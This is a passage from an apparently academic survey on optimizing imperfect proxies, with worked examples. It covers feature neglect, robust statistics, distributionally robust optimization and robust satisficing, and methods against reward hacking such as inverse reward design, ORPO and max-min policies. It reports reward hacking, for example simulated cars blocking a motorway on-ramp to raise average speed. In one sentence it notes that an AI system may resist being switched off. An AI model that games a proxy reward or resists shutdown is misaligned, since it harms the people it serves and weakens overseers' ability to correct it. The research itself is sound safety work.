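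The size of the effect depends on λ. Suppose there are three equally important dimensions and 12 units of effort, that quality is the square root of effort, and that evaluators cover the first two dimensions with the correct weights. The ideal division is 4, 4 and 4. The agent chooses about 5.3, 5.3 and 1.3 when λ = 0.5, and about 5.97, 5.97 and 0.06 when λ = 0.9. As the evaluation becomes its only motive, the agent approaches complete neglect of the third dimension, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

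Wang and Huang also argue that the gap widens as agents use more tools. They assume that a fixed share of tool pairs add new dimensions of quality, such as whether the agent used one tool's output properly in the other. Going from ten tools to a hundred raises the number of pairs from 45 to 4,950. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of dimensions it covers falls towards zero. But this share counts every dimension equally. Evaluators could cover a small share of the dimensions and still capture most of the true goal, if the uncovered ones carry little weight in it.

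A proxy can include every feature people care about and still fail if it weights them in the wrong proportions. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that rise with each of these features but trade them off at different rates from the true goal. In one example, an AI agent runs a restaurant, and the features are the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. A proxy can rise with both and still be highest when the agent gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

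Cross and colleagues' general result concerns the frontier, the set of states in which no feature can rise unless another falls. If the features have upper and lower limits, then for any frontier state worse than the best one, fully optimizing some proxy of this kind leaves the true goal no higher than it is in that state. The worst state on the frontier therefore determines how bad the outcome can be. They stress that they have shown only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one.

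In the worked example, the proxy 1.1x + y + z has this fault even though it includes every feature. Maximizing it gives (12, 0, 0), where min(x, y, z) is 0. Maximin over x, y and z is less fragile. Adding the missing feature as a candidate prevents complete neglect, but the trade-off can still be poor because it depends on how each candidate is scaled. If somebody records z in half units, the third candidate becomes 2z, and maximin gives (4.8, 4.8, 2.4). The true goal falls from 4 to 2.4. If the third candidate is 10z instead, the true goal falls to about 0.6.

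### Changing the proxy or stopping early

All of these harms depend on trade-offs between features. If health used none of the resources that produce exam results, the optimizer would gain nothing by reducing it, and the proof would fail at its second step. The theorems also describe only where optimization ends up, and Neth points out that no rate of getting there follows without further assumptions about the path. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* observes that it is unclear whether people could easily avoid scenarios like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's.

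Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two ways of avoiding them. The first is to hold every unmentioned feature at its present level. In the worked example, holding z at 4 leaves 8 units for x and y to share, and maximin stays at (4, 4, 4). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that keeping a machine from affecting a large and unknown set of features is difficult.

The second is to change the proxy as the world changes. But if the machine might sacrifice a large amount of a feature the proxy omits for a tiny gain in one it includes, its owner's maximin choice is to switch it off at once and gain nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient machine, which gives up omitted features only to put the freed resources into included ones.

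The *sensitivity* of a feature is how much a small increase in it adds to the true goal, divided by the cost of that increase. At (4, 2) in the happiness and beauty example, a small increase in beauty adds as much to the true goal as the same increase in happiness, at a quarter of the cost, so beauty is four times as sensitive. If an efficient machine's proxy contains the most sensitive features, then small enough improvements in the proxy also improve the true goal. If the owner keeps updating the proxy to contain the most and the least sensitive features, and the machine holds all others constant, the world approaches the best feasible state. This last result also assumes Compactness, diminishing or constant returns in the true goal, and costs that rise at a constant or increasing rate.

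Neth objects that these assumptions remove the reason for using a proxy. Different features become important in different states, so people must be able to measure each one when it becomes important. To calculate the sensitivities, they must also measure the true goal, and they would probably have to measure the other features to hold them constant. Someone who could do all this could optimize the true goal directly. The problems with Compactness also apply to this result. Neth does accept the broader lesson that changing a proxy can sometimes prevent harm.

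He has more sympathy for stopping early. People build the best proxy they can, optimize it until the true goal starts to fall, then stop and try to build a better one. They need to know only whether things are getting better or worse, which takes much less information than measuring every feature. The strategy may never reach the best state, and the first proxy may do harm from the start, but the harm stops before the unmentioned features are exhausted. In the happiness and beauty example, someone who starts at (2, 2) and stops in time could finish at (4, 2), with a total of 6, instead of continuing until the total falls to 4.25.

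Neth finds this plausible for public policy and for AI, but he sees several difficulties. An AI system may resist being switched off, though he thinks this problem is easier than constructing the ideal proxy for every state. Performance on the true goal may also fall for reasons unrelated to the optimizer, such as a natural disaster, and stopping would then lose a useful improvement. Most importantly, people may find it hard to tell that things are getting worse when they can't measure what is declining or when the effects take time to appear.

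On the route from (2, 2, 8) to (6, 6, 0), the right place to stop is (4, 4, 4), but both candidates rise steadily before and after it, so they can't be used to tell when to stop. An observer who can see the true goal, but checks it only at the states in the table, first notices a fall at (5, 5, 2), where the true goal is already back to its starting value of 2. If the observer learns of the fall one state late, the true goal is at 0.

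## Robust statistics: protection up to a stated amount of error

People who cannot list everything that matters may still be able to say roughly how wrong their model is. Since the 1960s, statisticians have accepted that their model of the data is slightly wrong, set a limit on how wrong it can be, and looked for a method that performs well for every error within that limit.

Peter Huber introduced this approach in 1964 with *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (reprinted in 1992). Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits the paper with the first comprehensive mathematical definitions of what it means for a model to be approximately valid. Huber's *contamination model* is

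F = (1 − ε)F₀ + εH.

F is the true distribution of the data. F₀ is a known distribution, and H is an unknown one that could be anything. ε now stands for the share of the data that comes from H.

Suppose the head teacher asks parents how many hours of homework children should have each week. Honest answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one hour, centred on the figure she wants to know. But a tutoring company that would profit from more homework has filled in some of the forms.

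The mean gives no protection here. If 5 percent of the forms name a figure 100 hours too high, the mean rises by 5 hours, and larger false answers would raise it further. The median, or middle answer, is much safer. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, a set of lecture slides, derives its largest possible error in a very large sample. In the worst case, every false answer lies far above the honest ones. Half of all answers must lie below the median, and these must all be honest, so the median is b hours too high, where

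(1 − ε)Φ(b) = ½, and therefore b = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))).

Φ(b) is the share of honest answers that are less than b hours above the true figure, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation.

| Share of false answers, ε | Largest error of the median, in hours |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 0.40 | 0.97 |
| 0.49 | 2.06 |
| 0.50 | no limit |

Among the estimators Loh considers, those that move by c when all the answers move by c, no other has a smaller worst-case error. For any ε below one half, there are two contaminated distributions with the same shape, one centred b above the true figure and the other b below it. The estimates for the two must differ by 2b, so at least one of them is wrong by b or more.

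A larger survey would not help much. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) bounds the median's error by a constant times the larger of two terms. One shrinks as the number of answers grows, but the other is ε, which stays the same.

The head teacher therefore has a guarantee only if she knows a limit on ε. If she allows for 5 percent false answers and the true share is 25 percent, the error can be about six times as large as she expected. She may also be unable to detect her mistake from the answers. *Robust Estimation and Inference with Categorical Data* (2024) constructs contamination that makes the data fit another version of the assumed model perfectly. For example, suppose half of parents want more homework and the company fills in 10 percent of the forms, always with a yes. The survey then shows 0.9 × 50 + 10 = 55 percent in favour, the same result that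 honest answers would give if 55 percent of parents wanted more.

### The right amount of the wrong kind of error

A guarantee can also fail when the limit on ε is correct. One of Huber's main results concerns the estimator with the smallest worst-case *variance* in large samples. Variance measures how much an estimate would vary from one survey to the next. This result assumes that the contamination is symmetric, so that false answers are too high as often as they are too low, and by the same amounts.

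The solution is a compromise between the mean and the median. It chooses the estimate T that minimizes the sum of ρ(xᵢ − T) over all the answers xᵢ, where

ρ(t) = t²/2 if |t| ≤ k, and k|t| − k²/2 otherwise.

Each answer pulls the estimate towards itself with a force that grows with distance, as it does for the mean, but only up to a limit of k. For ε = 0.05, Huber's formula gives a best k of about 1.4. Symmetric contamination of up to 5 percent can then raise the variance to at most 1.26 times the mean's variance on clean data. Under the same contamination, the mean's variance has no upper limit.

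But every answer from the tutoring company is too high. Loh's general theorem shows that the estimate settles where the upward and downward pulls balance. With symmetric contamination, this point is the true figure. If 5 percent of the answers are far too high, each pulls upwards with the maximum force of 1.4, and the balance point is about 0.09 hours above the true figure.

That error is small, but the variance guarantee doesn't cover it. With 10,000 answers, a head teacher who relied on that guarantee would report a margin of error of about 0.02 hours, while the estimate would be off by about four times that. Collecting more answers would shrink the reported margin but not the error. According to *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025), the large-sample behaviour of estimators like Huber's depends crucially on both ε and H, which are unknown, and in practice people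 commonly calculate as if there were no contamination.

Some errors fall outside the contamination model. Suppose every parent overstates the right amount of homework by one hour. The whole curve, including the median, moves up by one hour. Contamination cannot produce this shift at any ε below 1, because it leaves a fraction 1 − ε of the original curve in place, including its lowest answers. Huber's model limits how much of the data is bad, so, like a list of goals that all leave out health, it gives no protection against an error that all the data share.

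### A ball of distributions around the data

*Distributionally robust optimization* applies a similar idea to decisions. The decision maker considers every probability distribution within a distance r of the recorded data and chooses the option with the lowest worst-case average cost:

choose x to minimize the maximum of E_P[f(x, z)] over all P with Δ(P, P̂) ≤ r.

Here f(x, z) is the loss from option x when the unknown quantity is z, E_P is the average under distribution P, P̂ is the distribution of the recorded data, and Δ measures the distance between two distributions. A popular choice for Δ is the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance the recorded values would have to move to match the other distribution. The distributions within distance r of P̂ form a *ball* around the data. Some methods for AI systems build a similar set around a proxy reward.

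Suppose the school must choose between two heating contracts. In winters like those on record, a metered contract costs £10,000 on average and a partly insured one costs £12,000. Each degree colder adds £3,000 to the cost of the metered contract and £1,000 to the cost of the insured one. The worst distribution in the ball makes winters r degrees colder on average, so the worst-case costs, in thousands of pounds, are 10 + 3r and 12 + r. The head teacher should choose the metered contract if r is below 1 and the insured one if r is above 1.

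If the true distribution is in the ball, the contract's true average cost can't exceed its worst-case cost, for the same reason that maximin's floor holds when the true goal is on the list. The radius must therefore be large enough for the ball to include the true distribution, but a larger radius also raises the guaranteed cost.

Long, Sim and Zhou (2021), in *Robust Satisficing*, describe two ways of choosing it. The first uses a theorem by Fournier and Guillin. For S independent observations of N unknown quantities, and a distribution in which extreme values are rare enough, the probability that the true distribution is more than r away from the data is at most

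c₁ exp(−c₂ S r^max(N, 2)), for r ≤ 1,

where c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on the true distribution. To halve the radius at the same level of confidence, one needs four times as many observations if there are one or two unknown quantities, and about a thousand times as many if there are ten. Long and colleagues add that the constants are hard to estimate and the bound is probably loose, so people seldom use it to set r.

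The second way is cross-validation, in which the decision maker tries several radii on one part of the data and keeps the one that works best on the rest. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) recommends this or a similar resampling method, because the theoretical radius makes decisions too cautious. But *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) warns that the guarantee for the true distribution does not follow if one picks the radius heuristically.

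A smaller radius may be enough. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) points out that the cost bound can hold for the chosen option even when the true distribution is outside the ball. The smallest radius that makes the bound reliable is therefore never larger than the smallest radius at which the ball reliably contains the true distribution, but it has to be calculated separately for each decision problem. Similarly, maximin's floor can hold even when the true goal is neither on the list nor a mixture of the listed goals.

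Both ways of choosing the radius rely on past data. Fournier and Guillin's theorem concerns the distribution that generated the records. If future winters follow a different distribution, the theorem gives no assurance that the ball contains it.

More data can make matters worse. Suppose winters become two degrees colder than those on record. A school with few records might use a radius of 2.5, choose the insured contract with a guaranteed cost of 14.5, and pay 14. A school with a century of records might use a radius of 0.5, choose the metered contract with a guaranteed cost of 11.5, and pay 16. The second school pays more because its extra records shrank the ball around a centre that no longer described the winters ahead. Using only recent records reduces this risk but leaves fewer observations. Long and colleagues note that someone who plans week by week gets at most 52 observations from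 a year.

### Limiting the damage outside the set

With a radius of 1, both heating contracts have a worst-case cost of 13, so distributionally robust optimization ranks them equally. If winters are more than one degree colder, however, the metered contract becomes much more expensive than the insured one. This difference does not affect the ranking because the worst case is calculated only over the set.

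Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2007), in *Selected topics in robust convex optimization*, identify this as an assumption of robust optimization in general: decision makers are fully responsible for the consequences when the data fall inside the set, and only then. Their alternative, *globalized* robust optimization, also limits how badly a decision can fail outside it:

violation(x, ζ) ≤ α · distance(ζ, Z).

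Here ζ is the unknown data, Z is its normal range, and the violation is the amount by which decision x breaks some constraint, such as a budget. Inside the normal range the distance is zero, so the decision must satisfy the constraint. Outside it, the violation may be at most α times the distance. If the heating budget is 13 and the normal range extends to winters one degree colder, both contracts qualify with α = 3, but only the insured contract qualifies with α = 1.

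The decision maker still has to choose the normal range, the value of α, the units for distance and violation, and the directions in which the data could leave the normal range. If ζ describes only the temperature, the guarantee does not cover a doubling of the fuel price. *Globalized Robust Optimization for Nonlinear Uncertain Inequalities* (Ben-Tal, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to a wider class of constraints, and *Globalized distributionally robust optimization problems under the moment-based framework* (Ding, Huang and Wang, 2020) applied it to sets of distributions.

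*Robust satisficing*, the method that Long and colleagues propose, has no normal range. The decision maker names an acceptable average cost τ and looks for the option whose cost rises above it most slowly as the truth moves away from the data:

choose x to minimize k, subject to E_P[f(x, z)] ≤ τ + k · Δ(P, P̂) for every P.

They call the smallest such k the option's *fragility*. With a target of 11, only the metered contract is acceptable, with a fragility of 3, because the insured contract already costs 12 in ordinary winters. With a target of 12, the insured contract is better, with a fragility of 1. If winters become two degrees colder, the insured contract costs at most 12 + 1 × 2 = 14.

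Long and colleagues argue that a target cost is easier to choose than a radius, but calculating a figure from the guarantee still requires knowing how far the truth is from the data. They use Fournier and Guillin's theorem to bound the probability of a large distance, which again assumes that the future resembles the source of the records. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) instead uses held-out data to estimate the probability of missing the target. This avoids assumptions about how rare extreme values are, but the held-out data may also become out of date.

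The guarantee also depends on the choice of distance. Some measures compare two distributions outcome by outcome and are undefined or infinite when one includes an outcome that the other rules out. As Long and colleagues point out, robust satisficing with such a measure offers no guarantee if the true distribution includes an outcome absent from the data, such as a winter colder than any recorded. The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem because it accounts for how far apart outcomes are, and a new temperature is only some number of degrees from the recorded ones.

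The guarantee can also weaken nonlinearly as the error grows. *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) replaces the term k · Δ with a power of it. A high power keeps performance close to the target for small errors but gives much less protection against large ones. In the extreme case, the guarantee holds fully up to some distance and gives no protection beyond it.

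### Is a target just a radius by another name?

*Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026) raises two objections to robust satisficing. One is that there may be no finite k. In its example, a planner chooses a hub's location to minimize customers' average squared distance from it. Moving a few customers very far away changes the distribution only slightly in Wasserstein distance but greatly increases the average squared distance, so no finite k is large enough if customers can live anywhere.

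Their other objection is that robust satisficing is often ordinary robust optimization "in disguise". They prove that at least one of the best satisficing decisions is also the best robust decision for some radius, under conditions that mainly require the cost to be convex in the decision and concave in the unknown quantity. In the heating example, a target of 11 leads to the same choice as a radius below 1, and a target of 12 to the same choice as a radius above 1.

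Long and colleagues describe a stock-ordering problem in which robust optimization can give too little protection. Suppose a district has five schools, each of which may need up to 10 extra textbooks. A book costs 1 in advance or 2 in an emergency. The planner's set contains every case in which the schools need at most 10 books in total. In the worst case, one school needs all 10, and nobody knows which. Stocking one book at every school would cost 5 and save only 2 in that case, so the robust solution is to order nothing, with a worst-case cost of 20.

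Robust satisficing with a target of 10 orders two books for each school. This raises the worst-case cost within the set to 26, but if every school needs 10 books, the total cost is 90 instead of 100. Kurtz and van Parys's theorem doesn't cover this problem, because the emergency cost is not concave in the number of books needed. Even so, a planner who used robust optimization with a larger set, allowing for up to 22 books in total, would also stock two at each school. However, robust optimization orders books in advance only if the set allows for more than 20, while robust satisficing orders some for any positive target up to 50.

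Kurtz and van Parys are mainly interested in machine learning predictions, which are often accurate but have provable error limits too wide to be useful. They propose comparing each decision with the best robust decision someone could make if they knew the size of the error but not its direction. For errors of up to three degrees, the metered contract can cost up to 4 more than that benchmark and the insured one at most 2, so the insured contract is better. For errors of up to 1.5 degrees, the figures are 1 and 2, so the metered contract is better. The head teacher still needs to decide which errors to consider, how to measure them and, in the general method, how quickly the gap may grow with the error.

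### Charging for distance from the listed models

Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, start from a list Q of probability models, as Wald did, but drop his assumption that the correct one is on it. Their decision maker also considers every other probability distribution p, with a penalty for its distance from the list. An option f has the value

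V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + min over q in Q of c(p, q) },

where u is utility and c(p, q) is the penalty. In the version that is easiest to compute, c(p, q) = λR(p‖q), where R is the *relative entropy*, the average of ln(p/q) under p. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. A smaller λ means a greater fear that the whole list is wrong. With an infinite λ, distributions outside the list have no influence, and the rule becomes maximin over the listed models.

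Suppose the head teacher is considering a school trip that scores 10 if it goes well and 0 if it doesn't. One model gives it a 90 percent chance of going well and the other 80 percent. An ordinary school day would score 7.

| λ | Value of the trip | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| infinite | 8.0 | trip |
| 20 | 7.6 | trip |
| 5 | 5.9 | school day |
| 2 | 3.2 | school day |

At λ = 5, the distribution that determines the value gives the trip only a 35 percent chance of going well. The average score under it is about 3.5, and the penalty for its distance from the 80 percent model adds about 2.4.

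Because V(f) is a minimum over all distributions, it also gives a guarantee. If the true distribution is p\*, the option's true average utility is at least V(f) minus the penalty for p\*. As with robust satisficing, the guarantee weakens as the truth gets further from the list, and calculating its size requires knowing that distance. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues derive their rule from conditions on preferences, as Gilboa and Schmeidler did for maximin. Those conditions leave the choice of λ to the decision maker. λ also depends on the utility scale, so someone who multiplied all the scores by ten would have to multiply λ by ten to keep the same choices.

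Relative entropy also becomes infinite if p gives any probability to an outcome that has zero probability under every listed model. Suppose the trip could end in a serious accident that scores −1,000, but both models give it zero probability. The accident then has no effect on the trip's value, however small λ is. If its true probability is 1 percent, it lowers the true average score by about 10, which is more than the trip was worth. The general rule permits other penalties that stay finite in such cases, but the head teacher can use one only if she has thought of the accident and given it a score.

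## Candidate sets built around a proxy reward

When designers of robots and other artificial agents write a reward function, they can also overlook situations the agent will later encounter. They seldom have a list of alternative goals, so some methods build a candidate set around the one reward function they wrote, treating it as a proxy for the true goal.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) is an early example. It describes a hypothetical engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function with dirt and grass in mind and never considers lava. The paper treats her reward function as evidence about what she wants rather than a definition of it.

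They assume that a designer tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment she is thinking of, which they call the training environment. In symbols,

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · V),

where V is the average true reward that a robot would earn in the training environment by following the written reward. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and a larger β means a more reliable designer. Given a prior over possible true rewards, Bayes' rule then yields a posterior.

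Each possible reward is a weighted sum of features, one of which might equal 1 on lava and 0 elsewhere. The training environment has no lava, so the weight on this feature doesn't affect behaviour there. Alice's reward therefore provides no evidence about that weight, and rewards that punish lava remain as plausible as they were before she wrote it.

The robot samples rewards from the posterior and applies maximin, using the sample as its candidate set. Suppose each step subtracts 1 from the score, the direct route takes 6 steps, two of them across lava, and a detour takes 10. If the sampled weights on lava are −10, 0 and 10, the direct route scores −26, −6 and 14, while the detour always scores −10. Maximin selects the detour because its worst score is higher. Maximizing the average score would select the direct route, which averages −6 because the positive and negative lava weights cancel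 out.

The same caution would keep the robot away from unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold and suggest that the robot use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions.

Maximin is also sensitive to the choice of zero point. If the designers measure features so that one route scores 0 under every candidate, the robot takes that route unless another scores above 0 under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points and got the best results by measuring each reward relative to the robot's average behaviour in the training environment.

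### When no feature can represent lava

A lava indicator makes the robot's task easy, because the designer has already marked lava as a separate category. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore ran a harder test on a simulated grid, where the robot had no lava indicator and received only 50 numbers describing each square. These numbers followed a different distribution for each kind of ground. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test map was 5 percent lava.

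The robot still avoided lava far more reliably than one that followed the written reward literally. The numbers describing lava were unlike those describing familiar ground, so rewards that fitted the training environment equally well assigned lava different values. All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, which hid the unfamiliar numbers that should have made the robot cautious.

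The method depends on the prior giving some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that it would probably fail if the robot's features were only the red, green and blue values of each square. For example, suppose dirt is red, the target is yellow, and lava is the orange exactly halfway between them. Every weighted sum of colour values then scores lava halfway between dirt and the target, so every candidate that scores the target above dirt also scores lava above dirt. Drawing a larger sample would not help, because the new candidates would have the same error.

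### Correlation under a reference policy

A different way to build the set is to ask how closely the proxy and the true reward agree during ordinary behaviour. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, take a reference policy and look at the moves it makes, where a move is a situation together with the action taken in it. They call a proxy *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward over those moves is r, and r is above zero:

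r = average of [(proxy − its mean) / its standard deviation] × [(true reward − its mean) / its standard deviation].

Moves count in proportion to how often the reference policy makes them, and later moves count for less. The two rewards can therefore differ by any amount on moves the reference policy never makes, and by a lot on moves it rarely makes.

One example is a simulated motorway where an AI system controls a few cars. The true goal is to keep total commuting time low, and the proxy is average speed. When cars drive much as people do, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But a system that optimizes average speed learns to block the on-ramp with its cars, so that traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars behind the blockage never arrive. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so this behaviour had almost no influence on the correlation between average speed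 and commuting time.

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as optimizing an r-correlated proxy and ending up with a lower true return than the reference policy. Their remedy, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

maximize J(π, proxy) − λ√χ².

J(π, proxy) is the average proxy reward of policy π. To calculate χ², let L be the frequency of a move under π divided by its frequency under the reference policy. Then χ² is the average of L − 1 over the moves that π makes. It is zero when the two policies behave identically, and it grows quickly when π often makes moves that the reference policy rarely makes.

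On the motorway, the reference policy had a true return of −2,280. Optimizing the proxy alone lowered this to −57,380, and ORPO raised it to −1,150, close to the −930 from training on the true reward. These figures use the penalty strength that gave each method its best true return, which a designer could not measure in practice.

### The worst reward in the set

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use this definition to build a candidate set of every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy over the reference policy's moves. They then look for the policy with the highest worst-case return over that set. As in distributionally robust optimization, one number controls the size of the set. Here that number is r, and a smaller r makes the set larger.

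They put the proxy and all the candidates on a common scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the reference policy's moves. This gives maximin the shared zero point and units that it needs. Every candidate then has the form

R = rP + √(1 − r²) · E,

where P is the rescaled proxy and E is an error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that is uncorrelated with P. The set fixes the size of the error but leaves open which moves it affects.

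In the small example of the text generator with good, fair and poor answers, the proxy has a correlation of 0.88 with true value. The candidate set has two members, because with three answers only two errors fit the description, and one is the negative of the other.

| Answer | Share under the reference policy | Proxy | Candidate 1 (the true reward) | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
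| Fair | 49% | −1.02 | −0.91 | −0.88 |
| Poor | 2% | 1.25 | −2.19 | 4.39 |

The candidates roughly agree about the common answers but disagree completely about the rare one. Always giving the poor answer maximizes the proxy but has a floor of −2.19. The maximin policy has a floor of 0.86. It gives the good answer about 95.5 percent of the time and the poor answer the other 4.5 percent, as a hedge against candidate 2. Its average true value on the original scale is 0.88, compared with 0.74 for the reference policy and 0.4 for the policy that maximizes the proxy.

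Liu and colleagues derive a formula for the floor of any policy π:

floor(π) = r·p − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − p²),

where p is the policy's average rescaled proxy reward. The first term is the part of the proxy's improvement that the policy keeps under every candidate. The second is the damage from the worst possible error. The reward function that causes this damage is

R\*(move) = rP − √(1 − r²) · (L − 1 − pP) / √(χ² − p²).

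R\* tends to be low where L is high, so it penalizes the moves that π makes much more often than the reference policy does. Finding a maximin policy thus becomes a single optimization much like ORPO's, which rewards a high proxy score and penalizes distance from the reference policy.

Their Theorem 1 states the guarantee:

J(π, true reward) − J(reference policy, true reward) ≥ floor(π),

measured in standard deviations of the true reward. Some candidate attains the floor, so no stronger guarantee could follow from the correlation alone. Laidlaw and colleagues had proved a weaker bound, (p − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r. For a text generator that always gives the good answer, their bound is 0.55 and the floor is 0.70.

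One of the theorem's two conditions is that the true reward belongs to the set. Any true reward that varies over the reference policy's moves has some correlation with the proxy, so it belongs to the set if r equals that correlation. This condition is much weaker than requiring designers to list the right features, because the true reward may depend on things no designer has listed, provided that the situation and the action together determine it.

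The value of r doesn't have to be exact. When a policy's proxy score is at least as high as the reference policy's, the floor rises with r, so underestimating the correlation only makes the guarantee more cautious, but overestimating it can make the guarantee false. With r set to 0.99 for the text generator, maximin would choose the same policy but give it a floor of 0.97, when its true score is 0.86.

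The other condition is that π never makes a move that the reference policy never makes. The correlation places no limit on the rewards of such moves, so in the worst case they are arbitrarily bad. The guarantee can therefore cover a policy that makes the reference policy's moves in different proportions, but not one that adds new moves.

Liu and colleagues also propose a linear version, which considers only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, with no negative weights. The smaller set makes the policy less cautious, and a designer can see which features the policy neglects from the weights of the worst-case reward. However, this version requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of those features.

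### A test with features that training left out

Liu and colleagues tested the two versions in up to five environments, with five random seeds in each, and trained every policy on the proxy alone.

- In the traffic environment, the proxy uses speed where the true reward uses commuting time. Both also count acceleration and the distance between cars.
- In a simulated pandemic, the agent sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out their political cost.
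- In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy counts the cost of treatment and the true reward counts the risk to the patient's health.
- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy adds a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler.
- In a language environment, a small reward model with 70 million parameters serves as the proxy, and one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward.

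The main baseline was ORPO. Both methods normally estimate L with a *discriminator*, a network that learns to tell the two policies' moves apart. Liu and colleagues found that the discriminator in the original ORPO program had barely learned anything. In the traffic environment, its error stayed at about 1.4, the value for pure guessing. They therefore added ORPO with a properly trained discriminator as a second baseline. In the language environment, they also tested the average of five reward models.

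To choose r, they trained a policy for each value from 0.1 to 0.9 and aimed to keep the value whose policy had the best worst-case score. This gave 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for diabetes, and 0.4 for both tomatoes and language. They concede that nobody has a principled method for choosing r. The value selected this way may not be the actual correlation, so the procedure doesn't establish that the true reward is in the set.

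The most informative test uses a true reward with a feature that was absent from training. Liu and colleagues scored each policy against the worst weighted sum of the proxy's features, and then did the same with the true reward's features. The true reward replaced speed with commuting time in the traffic task and added political cost in the pandemic task. The reference policy scores 0 in every column.

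| Method | Traffic, proxy's features | Traffic, true reward's features | Pandemic, proxy's features | Pandemic, true reward's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | −0.69 | −0.83 | −2.41 | −2.65 |
| ORPO, trained discriminator | −0.44 | −0.45 | −1.36 | −1.36 |
| General max-min | −0.06 | −0.06 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| Linear max-min | 0.20 | −0.12 | 0.65 | −0.17 |

With the proxy's features, the linear version scored above 0 in both environments, so it beat the reference policy under every reward in its set. With the true reward's features, which include one the proxy lacks, it scored below 0 in both, so that guarantee no longer held. It also lost its lead over the general version in the traffic environment, but stayed well ahead in the pandemic environment, at −0.17 against −1.11.

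The general version's scores did not change. In the pandemic environment, its policy incurred no political cost on average, so counting political cost in the reward could not lower its score. The same was true of ORPO with a trained discriminator, whose score also did not change. Avoiding unfamiliar behaviour seems to have kept both policies away from the missing feature, but in another environment the familiar behaviour might cause the neglected harm.

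Liu and colleagues also drew 1,000 random weightings of the true reward's features at each of several correlations. The general version had the highest average score and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. This suggests that it does well on typical rewards of this kind, but doesn't show how well it does in the worst case.

### A better floor and a better result

The linear version's pandemic policy incurred political costs. Its proxy return was −5.93 and its true return was −9.90, and the two rewards differ only in the political term, which the proxy omits. This drop was the largest of any method, but the policy still had the best true return in that environment.

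The method with the best worst-case score often differed from the one with the best true return. In the next table, true returns are in each environment's own units (thousands for diabetes). Worst-case scores are in standard deviations and cover the full set of correlated rewards.

| Environment | True return, reference policy | True return, ORPO | True return, general max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, general max-min |
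|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Diabetes | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The max-min policy had a better worst-case score than ORPO in every environment, although ORPO with a trained discriminator beat it on tomatoes, at −1.09. ORPO had a higher true return than the max-min policy in traffic, tomatoes and language. In the pandemic environment, ORPO's true return fell below the reference policy's, which counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. The average of five reward models reached only 16.12 in the language environment.

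All of the max-min policies have negative worst-case scores. The reference policy's worst-case score is 0, because p and χ² are both 0 for it. A true maximin policy would therefore score at least 0 in the worst case, so training didn't produce one in any of the five environments. In traffic, the theorem guarantees only that the policy is no more than 268 standard deviations worse than the reference policy. The policies did beat the reference policy on the true reward in all five environments, but the guarantee was no reason to expect this.

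Other results suggest that training fell well short of the best achievable worst case. In the traffic experiment, Liu and colleagues scored the policy trained for r = 0.9 at r = 0.9, where it should have excelled. It scored −9,330, while the policy trained for r = 0.3 scored −22 on the same test.

The worst-case scores are estimates, and they leave out any moves that the reference policy never made. On the tomato task, the policy trained for r = 0.1 scored −1.12 when tested at r = 0.4, better than the policy trained for r = 0.4, which scored −1.37. But its true return was 0.13, compared with 5.96 for the reference policy. On the scale of the worst-case scores, that is a drop of nearly 12 standard deviations, far worse than the estimated worst case.

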